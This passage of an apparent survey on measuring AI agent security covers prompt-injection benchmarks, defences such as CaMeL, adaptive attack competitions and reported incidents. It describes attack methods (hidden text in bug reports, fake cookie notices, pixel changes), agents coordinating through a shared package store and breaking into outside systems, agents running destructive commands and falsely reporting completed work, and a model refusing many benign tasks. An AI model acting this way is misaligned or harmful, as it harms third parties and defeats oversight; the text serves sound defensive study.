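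| LLMbda agent | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 0 of 291 | 2 of 141 |
| LLMbda agent | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |

Garby and colleagues' figure of "138/141" is the number of attacks resisted with the policies off, according to the note to their results, so only three got through. The figure is easy to misread because their discussion gives it as an example of injections that get through.

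Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs with the policies off and in none of 588 with them on. The policies also cut the share of completed user tasks from about two thirds to 37.5%, which Garby and colleagues attribute to rules so strict that many tasks become impossible. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because it comes from 16 tasks, each run three times, but the researchers cite a similar drop on AgentDojo's chat tasks. Of those 21 tasks, TypeGuard, another system with strict rules, completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7. TypeGuard's designers say many of the tasks require flows of information that no secure policy would allow.

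AgentDojo's attacks predate CaMeL, and most of them try to add an action to the agent's plan, which CaMeL prevents even without policies. The policies are meant to stop an attacker who supplies a false value to an action already in the plan, and the benchmark contains few such attacks. The results therefore do not show that the policies have large drawbacks and add almost no security. The zero success rates are also less precise than they look. Three runs of one combination tend to have the same outcome, so Garby and colleagues count them as one observation. Counted this way, 141 runs without a successful attack are compatible with a success rate of up to 7.6%.

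Garby and colleagues had expected fixed plans to stop every attack in this group, but two succeeded. Both came from the plan described earlier, a loop with a branch for every tool, which the planner wrote when the user asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely. The researchers' expectation was a prediction about which programs a language model would write, and no theorem about CaMeL guarantees it.

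The LLMbda agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL run without policies because its planner can endorse untrusted values. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, the agent completed 26 of 48 tasks with MiMo-v2.5, down from 31, and 30 with Qwen3.7-plus, down from 36.

### A quoted review that counted as an attack

One of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation used the replaced payment file that also defeated the LLMbda agent. CaMeL's designers consider this attack outside their threat model. The other injection was in the travel setting, and it is doubtful whether it was an attack.

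In some AgentDojo cases, the scoring program decides whether an attack succeeded by searching for certain words. Suppose an attacker posts a hotel review that tells the agent to recommend the hotel, and the program searches the agent's answer for that recommendation. If the user asks to see the reviews and the agent quotes them, the program finds the attacker's sentence and records a successful attack, even though the agent only did what the user asked. This happened when CaMeL's agent quoted hotel reviews word for word.

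Garby and colleagues report that the same rule caused the only failure of TACIT, another defence, in two sets of 963 trials. The results for FIDES, a system that also tracks where data came from, exclude the case because FIDES's policies do not cover it. Garby and colleagues take this agreement among independent systems as a sign that such cases show a limit of tracking information flow, not a weakness in any one design. That reading is reasonable for the payment case, in which the user did leave the decision to a document. For the quoted review, however, the same program scored the systems, and a fault in that program would produce the same agreement.

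A reader can discount the quotation if the agent attributes it to an anonymous reviewer, but could be misled if the agent presents it in its own voice. A word search matches the quotation in both cases, and it can miss a recommendation that the agent has paraphrased.

Users found other faults in the benchmark. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that CAISI staff improved AgentDojo and fixed bugs in its standard scenarios. Success rates from before and after such fixes may not be comparable, even for the same model and defence.

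### One task shared by several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents to test their claim that separately secured agents can be insecure together. In the office setting, for instance, one agent handles email, another the calendar and a third the files, while a coordinating agent divides the user's request among them. Without attacks, the five models they tried completed an average of 71.7% of tasks in this version and 71.0% in the original, so dividing the tools did not make the tasks noticeably harder.

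They ran all 949 combinations with each model under three conditions: no added defence, CaMeL running separately on each agent, and multi-CaMeL, which also keeps tool outputs out of the instructions that one agent writes for another.

| Model | No added defence | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
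| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Separate CaMeL agents and multi-CaMeL differed by about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are good evidence about the mechanism. In each, one agent had copied text from a tool into its instructions to another agent, as the theorem predicts, and multi-CaMeL blocks this step.

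GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for 94% of the average of 12.9% without a defence, so that average is not a typical value. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so its results cannot be used to judge whether CaMeL improves security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general robustness, because the model may only resist the attacks in this benchmark.

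Multi-CaMeL's zero successful attacks are also a better result than its guarantee implies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the experiment without policies, so an attacker could still have changed an account number that the plan passed to a payment. No attack succeeded this way, which reflects the attacks tested as well as the defence. For each model, they calculate a 95% upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate, treating the 949 runs as independent. However, each user task occurs in about ten of those runs. If outcomes for the same task had a correlation of 0.1, the correction that Kaur uses would leave the equivalent of about 505 independent runs and raise the limit to about 0.75%.

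To measure how much the defenses reduced usefulness, they also used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents solve together. The completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower with separate CaMeL agents than with undefended ones, and multi-CaMeL lost another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because an agent had to write its whole plan before seeing any data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the coordinating agent's plan continued without accounting for the substitution.

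Before calculating these figures, Peters-Gill and colleagues removed 29 of the 141 tasks because nobody could complete them as written. Some required dates that the database did not cover. On these tasks, the language model that scored the answers had been grading how well an agent explained an unavoidable failure.

### Fixed plans for agents that use a screen

Many agents look at a screenshot and then click or type, as a person would, instead of using a dedicated tool for each action. A policy can easily restrict a payment tool, but restricting clicks is harder because the coordinates of a click reveal little about whether it will log in, delete a file or close a window.

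Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write a branch of the plan in advance for every situation it expects, such as an open browser or a cookie notice covering the page. While the plan runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan, and the interpreter follows the branch that fits the answer.

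| | AgentDojo plans | Screen plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Average branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

In the AgentDojo plans, 79.4% of the branches depended only on values already available to the planner. Outside data could influence the rest, which averaged fewer than one per plan. An attacker can steer the agent only at these remaining branches, so CaMeL's low attack rates on AgentDojo are weak evidence that it resists branch steering.

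Foerster and colleagues report that their agents keep up to 57% of the performance of a strong undefended agent on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in desktop programs. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks, and it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved 31 of the 109, or 28%. To get 57% in practice, someone would have to recognise which attempt succeeded, and the failed attempts might already have sent or deleted something.

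With UI-TARS, a small open model, the protected agent reportedly scored 19% higher than the undefended one. This compares the best of three protected attempts with the undefended agent's score, and both totals include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes because it can't check them. Without those 30, the published percentages imply that the undefended agent solved about 60 of 339 tasks. The protected one solved 51 on its first attempt and 77 within three. The experiment shows that fixed plans can work for agents that operate a computer through its screen, but they reduce performance more than the headline figures suggest.

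A fixed plan still allows branch steering, because an attacker can make the quarantined model misinterpret its input. Foerster and colleagues built two such attacks, both of which used an advertisement to send the agent to a website of the attacker's choice. In one, the advertisement looked like a cookie notice, and closing such a notice was part of the plan. In the other, small changes to the advertisement's pixels made the quarantined model give the wrong location for the button it was looking for.

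Two defences checked the model's answer against a second source. One compared the screen with the page's underlying code, and the other asked a separate model whether the proposed click made sense. Checking the code stopped the false cookie notice in simple image advertisements, but not in interactive ones whose code the attacker could write. The separate model could not reliably tell false notices from real ones without blocking many legitimate clicks. The pixel attack got past even the strictest version of the second check, which had a high rate of false alarms.

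These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but they don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed. They assume an attacker who knows the task and can roughly predict the plan. A routine step like closing a cookie notice is easy to predict because it occurs in almost every browsing task. Predicting the plan would be much harder for a money transfer, where the attacker might have to mislead the model several times in a row at the right points.

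### Attacks written for the model under test

Most of the rates given so far come from fixed attacks written without access to the system under test. A real attacker can see how the agent responds and revise the attack. CAISI measured the difference this can make for agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version.

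CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against the model on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest attack in the original collection. Because they hadn't used the final tasks to develop the attacks, the increase can't come from attacks that fit only particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and chat settings without being adjusted for them.

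Both measurements used the same model, tools and scoring. The 11% therefore depended on the set of old attacks as much as on the model, and anyone who had used it as the probability of infection in an epidemic model would have been wrong by a factor of seven.

CAISI also tested repeated attacks. For five injected goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% within 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would succeed practically every time, so the 80% figure means that cases differ widely. Some attacks work on most attempts, while others rarely or never work. The 57% average does not show this variation, and it counts sending a harmless email the same as running a malicious program on the user's computer.

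*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of adaptive attackers, a public competition with 464 participants, 13 models and a prize fund of 40,000 dollars. Participants wrote text for one place in an agent's data, such as a comment in a code file, saw how the agent responded, and could revise the text as often as they liked. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The other nine scenarios required only one of these. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

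These rates aren't directly comparable with CAISI's 81%, which is how often a finished attack worked. The competition divided 8,648 successful attacks by all 271,588 attempts, including first drafts and failed ideas, for an overall rate of 3.2%. Participants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for scoring, and 12.8% of the submissions succeeded. The judges never looked at the rest, so the count of successful attacks may omit some that worked. An attacker needs only one working attack, and even the most resistant model's 0.5% would amount to about 100 if the attempts were spread evenly over the models.

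The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition ended. If participants had been running out of weaknesses to find, the growth should have slowed. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Participants had advantages that an outsider would often lack, since they could read the conversation so far and knew the exact tool call they had to provoke. But each attack was a single text, so they couldn't draw the agent into a longer exchange.

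### Proof and detection under an adaptive attacker

A model trained to resist injections, a filter that scans emails and a second model that reviews each click all have to recognise an attack to stop it. The evidence for such a defence is how often it stopped the attacks that people tried, and new attacks can overturn that evidence, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, for the finding that adaptive attacks easily bypass defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

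The security arguments for CaMeL, multi-CaMeL and the LLMbda agent are based on how the software is built. If their assumptions hold, a cleverer injection doesn't help the attacker, because the planner never reads it. But in experiments where agents worked together, one agent's tool output reached another's planner, which CaMeL's design assumes can't happen. Foerster and colleagues' attacks also caused a harm that the guarantees don't cover. The agent kept to its plan, as guaranteed, but the attacker chose which branch of the plan it followed.

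The checks that Foerster and colleagues added to prevent branch steering relied on recognising false notices and altered images, and they failed in the same way as other detectors. An agent's security can therefore depend on detection even if its designers have proved a theorem about its core. A single attack success rate doesn't show whether the core or the detector stopped the attacks. One way to separate their contributions is to group attacks by whether the plan could carry them out, as Garby and colleagues did. Their grouping shows that fixed plans alone should stop two thirds of the banking combinations.

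Fixed attacks are still useful for testing a design that relies on a security proof. The nine failures of separate CaMeL agents came from AgentDojo's ordinary attacks, and each was a counterexample to the assumption that securing every agent secures the system. But fixed attacks can't establish that the attack success rate would be low against people who are trying to raise it.

Chu surveyed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as text that enters an agent's memory in one conversation and takes effect weeks later. None covered harm planted in the model during training either. Chu classified the papers alone and acknowledges that the count for any one category may be off by one, and a benchmark could have appeared since the search ended in April 2026. But a test that resets the data before each run, as AgentDojo does, can't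 reveal attacks that span sessions. It would also miss the weakness Muruaga identified in his own check, which is that an agent could read a document in one session and send it in the next.

### Agents that notice the test and users who change roles

A simulated workplace can also distort an agent's behaviour when there is no attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes gave three models 12 ordinary tasks, such as handling a refund or preparing for a new employee's arrival, and checked whether the agents completed the tasks and kept sensitive data from the wrong people. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times per model. A fourth model played the user and scored the results.

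Agents rarely mentioned that they were in a simulation, and only in one task, booking a flight on a website. After the site rejected a card, one agent remarked that this seemed to be a demonstration site and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking page, so it decided to "create mock reservation details" and add the flights to the user's calendar. On a real site, the same agent might have reported the problem or tried again, so these runs are poor evidence about how it handles real bookings.

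Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often agents respond to signs of a test, because they can do so without mentioning the signs. Claude Fable 5 may have done this in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, where it refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks even though they contained no attack. The researchers suspect that the model associates the benchmark's environment with attacks, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, the benchmark understates how useful the model would be at work. The model's 1.5% attack success rate may also understate the risk in real use, because the model cannot obey an injection in a task it refuses, and it might accept the same tasks at work.

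The model that played the user caused other problems. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it began to act as the assistant. In one, the agent reported that it had scheduled a meeting, and the simulated user replied by offering to schedule it. Baek and colleagues found that these conversations usually recovered after a few turns, with no apparent effect on the scores. A more serious problem was that the simulated user invented facts. When one agent said it couldn't find the details of a booking, the simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, and the agent continued as if they were real. Giving the simulated user more information about its situation made this less common.

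The same risk applies to any security test in which a model simulates a person. If a defence asks the user before sending a payment, for example, the test understates its protection when the simulated user approves requests that a real person would question, and overstates it when the simulated user is more careful than a busy employee.

Agents also gave false reports of what had happened. In a flight booking, an agent clicked the payment button and, without looking at the page again, announced that a message had confirmed the payment. According to the log, the browser was still on the payment page. The agent then entered two flights in the calendar and told the user that everything was complete. In a refund case, another agent correctly noted that it must not reveal the company's internal warnings about a customer. It then revealed them to that customer and recorded that it had not revealed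 them.

A test that relied on the agents' own reports would have scored both runs as successes. The problem is worse with prompt injection, because the attacker can tell the agent to hide what it did. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition usually had to do this, so the competition used a program to compare the actual tool calls with the target action in most scenarios, and a language model to judge whether the final answer revealed the attack.

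Baek and colleagues had people review a sample of the runs to check the model's scoring. The people agreed with the model on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and on 390 of 408 in Korea's. In one disagreement, an agent was supposed to summarise a list of reported software problems without revealing secrets in them, but it read only the titles, so it never saw a secret. The model scored this as safe, while the human reviewer held that the run had not tested how the agent handled secrets.

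The two institutes got different results even with the same tasks, models and scoring criteria. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model did everything correctly in 58% of Singapore's runs, the highest share of the three models, but in only 35% of Korea's, the lowest. The institutes had agreed on the main features of the test but differed in details such as how the agent reached the simulated user and which tools were copies. If different teams tested two defences, a difference of this size could therefore come from the test environments alone.

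Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion as not applicable if the agent never reached the step it concerned, so that failure to do the task wouldn't count as safety. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, 19.1% of the criteria were marked this way for one model. An attack success rate calculated over all runs doesn't exclude such cases. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without any defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite followed only 2.1% of the injections, far fewer than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it also completed only 27.8% of the user tasks when there was no attack, so it may have been equally unable to carry out the attacker's instructions.

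## Evidence from live systems and failures of test isolation

Almost every test of an agent assumes that each run is isolated from the other runs and from the outside world. If runs can exchange data, 100 runs may not be 100 independent trials, and the upper limits that researchers calculate from them will be too low. If an agent can escape the test environment, the test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In 2026, the isolation assumption failed in tests at two leading AI companies.

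### Containers that share a network

Developers usually run each agent in its own container, a partitioned space on a computer with separate files and programs. Wu, Ying and colleagues, whose epidemic model depends on how agents reach one another, investigated whether separate containers prevent agents from communicating. They examined 14 deployments from 15 public code repositories, covering agents that write programs, browse the web, or operate desktops and phones. They read the default settings and published launch instructions, then tried selected communication routes in five small tests.

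One test used mini-SWE-agent, a programming agent that can start its containers with Docker. The researchers created two containers with the unmodified code, and Docker put both on its default network. They started a small server in the first container and tried to read from it in the second. A read failed before they had sent any data, so the second container did not already have a copy. They then sent three newly generated strings, which arrived intact. When the researchers disconnected the second container from the network, it could still run commands but could no longer read from the first.

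| Software | What separates the runs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with Docker | Separate containers on one default network | Three strings passed between containers |
| Harbor with Docker | A separate network for each project | The request to the other container timed out |
| Inspect | No network in the sandbox | Read from the source code |
| τ-bench, shop tasks | A new copy of the data for each trial | The copies were independent |
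| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | Different names for result files, but one shared workspace | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| BrowserGym with WebArena | Separate browser sessions, but shared accounts and applications | Possible route, read from the source code |

The probe used no language model, and the researchers gave the second container the address of the first. It therefore doesn't show whether an agent would look for its neighbours or find them, or how often agents communicate in practice. The BrowserGym route is even less certain because the software's scheduling rules keep some tasks from running at the same time, although text left in a shared account could still reach a later run.

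The audit refutes the assumption that separate containers are enough to isolate runs. It also shows that readers can't tell from a benchmark's name how well its runs were isolated, because different teams launch the same tasks on different infrastructure. Of two success rates published for the same benchmark, one could come from independent runs and the other from connected runs.

### A message board inside a shared service

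An open channel does not mean that agents will communicate, but some at OpenAI did. In July 2026 the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant to isolate these agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and most of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

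The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a store of software packages it ran internally. All these agents shared one copy of the store, and as METR understands it, Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to keep users' activity apart. An agent could leave text where other agents would find it, using only the permissions needed to install a package.

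The failed assumption was that separate sandboxes would keep the agents apart. An engineer could have caught this with a simple test, storing a random string from one sandbox and searching for it from another, much as Wu, Ying and colleagues did with their containers.

OpenAI did not need such a test to learn about the problem, because its agents had already revealed it. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report on the incident:

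- In mid-May, agents in a training run began leaving one another notes in the package store. They used credentials that OpenAI had given them and did not need to exploit a flaw.
- Around 26 May, an internal team saw activity on the message board and forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
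- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the known weak points.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. A day later, agents found another way to leave messages in the store.

A test that repeated only the old route would probably have passed on 7 July. OpenAI needed the broader property that nothing one run writes can reach another run by any route. To test it, an engineer would have to list every kind of record the store keeps, including traces of ordinary requests, and try each one as a route. This takes more work than a single probe but needs no language model.

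OpenAI also assumed that the package store offered no way out to the internet. A simple connection test would have given false reassurance, because the network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect directly on 9 July. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the store. Finding such a flaw takes a skilled attack on the store, so a simple test could not have been relied on to reveal it. However, agents had already reached the internet through another flaw in the same store in May, so no one should have still treated the store as a dependable barrier.

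Several of OpenAI's protections failed through one component, the store that supplied packages. It also carried messages between runs and provided the route to the internet. OpenAI concludes that security controls must be independent of one another. Yang's judges were not independent either.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, because the specified weakness can't always be used to break in. METR reports that agents given such tasks were usually the ones that began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their attempts to learn how that program worked.

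OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

Peters-Gill and colleagues removed impossible tasks from a benchmark, which makes completion rates fairer but also removes a condition under which agents may start to look for forbidden routes. A sandbox test could deliberately include some impossible tasks and record what the agents try after the permitted methods fail.

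### An internet connection that the prompt denied

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, versions of its model Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a secret text. The prompt told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

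An engineer would very probably have caught this with a quick test before the first run, by trying to load a public web page from every machine in the environment. The connection was open, so the agents did not need to exploit a flaw to use it. Anthropic says that checking all internet paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The check has to include the machines an agent can reach during the exercise as well as the one where it starts.

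The agents responded differently when they met real systems:

- In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real web address. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In every run its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had considered that this might be the real internet, but then concluded that everything was simulated.
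- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company had no connection with the exercise.

The agents in these runs treated real systems as part of a test, partly because the prompt said so, which is the reverse of the problem with agents that notice a test. A designer therefore can't rely on an agent's caution to make up for a leak in the sandbox when the agent's instructions rule out the possibility of a leak.

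Anthropic notes that only the newest model stopped, but warns against drawing firm conclusions. Each model faced a different scenario, which may explain the difference in behaviour.

### Agents that take messages from several people

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests of hacking ability. Agents that handle ordinary email and chat have other weaknesses. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes six OpenClaw agents that ran on separate virtual machines for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, access to the group's Discord chat server, and files that stored its memories between sessions. The agents also used real email accounts. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

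Across the eleven cases the researchers present, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to one another. Some reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret, then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its email account as a last resort, asked the researcher to confirm, and went ahead. It lost access to its mail and had not reliably checked that the secret was gone.

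CaMeL and similar designs assume that the user's request is trustworthy, and this case challenges that assumption. The harmful instruction was the request itself, and it came through a chat channel that the owner shared with other people. If a CaMeL agent accepted requests from everyone on such a channel, its planner would receive the attacker's words directly.

Memory causes a second difficulty. OpenClaw puts its instruction and memory files into the model's context on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. An agent can therefore save what a stranger told it and read the note the next day, which violates Dongol's assumption about new sessions.

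Some problems arose without an attacker. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering the same messages, because its instructions did not say when to stop. The researchers needed several days to fix this. A single run with a fresh inbox would probably not have exposed the problem.

This study used weaker security settings than OpenClaw's defaults. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. An upgrade halfway through also changed whether scheduled tasks ran. The cases therefore show what can happen in a loosely secured installation that many people can reach. Shapira and colleagues say they were looking for critical vulnerabilities and did not try to estimate how often failures occur.

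### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

Commercial developers review their code more formally than most open-source projects do, which might make their agents safer. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break into a system, that they carried out in 2025 on unnamed products.

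The first product was an assistant for GitHub, a platform where programmers share code and report bugs. When the owner of a project tagged a bug report, the assistant read it, looked for the fault and could propose a fix. The testers worked on a copy of the product in an isolated environment, with access to its source code. They say having the source code saved time but was not essential.

Anyone allowed to file a bug report could attack the assistant. People can include text in a GitHub report that doesn't show on the page, so the project's owner could tag a report that looked harmless while the assistant read the hidden instructions in it. When a report contradicted the actual code, the assistant often trusted the report. It also posted detailed replies to failed attacks, which would help an attacker improve the next attempt.

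The developers had tried to limit the damage by permitting only commands that the assistant often used in benchmark tests. Several of these commands can start other programs, and the testers used them to run code of their choice. They then opened a connection to an outside server and found that they could reach storage containing copies of other projects' code. The benchmark tests had not shown what an attacker could do with the permitted commands.

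A prototype test could have revealed the weak command list by sending commands straight to the check, as Fokou's assume-compromise test does, and trying all the options of each permitted command. It would have missed the exposed storage unless its author had already known about the connection and included it in the prototype.

The second product let customers build their own agents and add tools written in Python. Because it was meant to run customers' code, the testers examined whether that code could get beyond its container. They found internal certificates and service addresses inside the container and no restriction on outgoing connections. Files from earlier sessions also remained, so one customer might be able to read another's data. An engineer could check for leftover files by saving a file in one session and looking for it in the next.

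The testers also asked the agent to write and run code that would connect to an outside server. The model flagged the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging page let customers run the same kind of code without the model, so they could still have run it there even if the model had refused every request.

The GitHub assistant's developers, when asked about their precautions, said that users who tag a report consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But owners can't knowingly consent to instructions they can't see. The developers had also relied on a cloud environment that already hosted other applications, but its monitoring did not flag the attack because the assistant's actions came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. The environment's good record came from running programs with fixed functions, so that record was weak evidence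 about an agent that writes and runs new code.

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. OpenClaw listed formal verification among its protections for tools, networking and authorisation, but the repository with the proofs was no longer available, and the reviewers could not find out what the developers had proved. They also note that OpenClaw's main session runs outside a sandbox by default, with the user's privileges. In theory, an injected instruction could make the agent change its own code or settings and switch off the protections the proofs described.

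### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

A count of incidents is a poor measure of how often a failure occurs. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review reached real organisations, but Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had an open internet connection. If all of them did, the failure rate among connected runs is 0.004%, but if only 600 did, it is 1%.

The numerator is also uncertain. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic later counted four incidents in seven runs, so its July total was incomplete.

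The 700 attackers in the OpenAI case shared discoveries, assigned one another work and read the same messages, so their decisions were not independent. By Zheng and colleagues' rule for interacting agents, the episode is close to a single data point.

The public record also depends on who looks for incidents and who reports them. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, but it found them only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta reported similar hacking by its models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. These disclosures may reflect more incidents, more searching, or both.

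Detection is especially difficult in a hacking test because the agent is supposed to attack something. Irregular argues that existing monitoring tools suit such tests poorly because they flag the offensive behaviour the test is meant to produce, The Record reports. An alarm would have to distinguish permitted targets from real ones. To make the record of incidents more complete, METR has called on AI companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder.

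### Causes that one incident can't separate

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and its training had sometimes rewarded the main model for probing its surroundings. Both may also have contributed. Because all these conditions were present together, the incident can't show which were necessary.

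Separating them requires an experiment. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions from Codex, its programming product. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell in some cases to less than 1% of its former level, which suggests that the research configuration mattered a great deal. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the comparison doesn't show which one made the difference. A small experiment could vary each separately, with the same model and tasks.

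### Developers who investigate themselves

Much of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in how readers interpret it. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the attack, but it bases this on tests it ran itself after it knew what the attack looked like. Its account of the warnings it missed also comes from its own investigation, but is more credible because it reflects badly on the company.

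The METR investigation is a partial check. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in credits for running models. OpenAI set the range of dates and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's own report, and the earlier incidents during training were outside the investigation's scope.

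The records were hard to trust. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. In roughly 7%, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, although every case the investigators found was small and obvious. Humans could not read so much text in the time available, so METR relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, the same model that some of the attacking agents ran on. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents lied but could not rule it out. It also found that they made errors and tended to describe the attackers' conduct too charitably.

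Irregular has also published an account of its part in the incidents, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The Record quotes Zack Korman, the head of another AI security company, who called the account "full of excuses". Anthropic has said it is discussing an outside review with METR.

The link between OpenAI's agents and the break-in has stronger support, because both companies recorded it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests. OpenAI then sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found among its agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store.

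## Moving from a simulated result to a claim about deployment

Suppose a company tests the email assistant in a sandbox, sees no unauthorised payment and wants to tell customers they can safely connect it to their bank accounts. This would be a deployment claim, a statement about how secure an agent will be in real use. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sets out a method for deciding how far a test supports such a claim. The paper uses "sandbox" more broadly than most writers on agents do, to mean any monitored, bounded test environment, from a simulator to a supervised real-world trial.

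### The parts of a test

Singh and colleagues describe a test apparatus as a list of eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). The right-hand column applies their list to the email assistant.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The assistant, including its model, instructions and payment check |
| E | Environment | An imitation mailbox and bank |
| B | Boundary | Network rules that keep the assistant away from real mail and money |
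| C | Inputs the tester can vary | User requests, ordinary emails and attacks |
| M | Monitors | Logs of tool calls and account balances |
| I | Interventions | A switch that stops a run |
| A | Preserved records | Software versions, emails, logs and results |
| R | Residual risk | Attacks that nobody tried and unknown routes out of the sandbox |

The list makes omissions easier to see. For example, a tester may log every tool call the assistant makes but use a simulated bank that never delays a payment. The tester then can't tell from the logs whether the assistant would pay twice when a real bank is slow to confirm.

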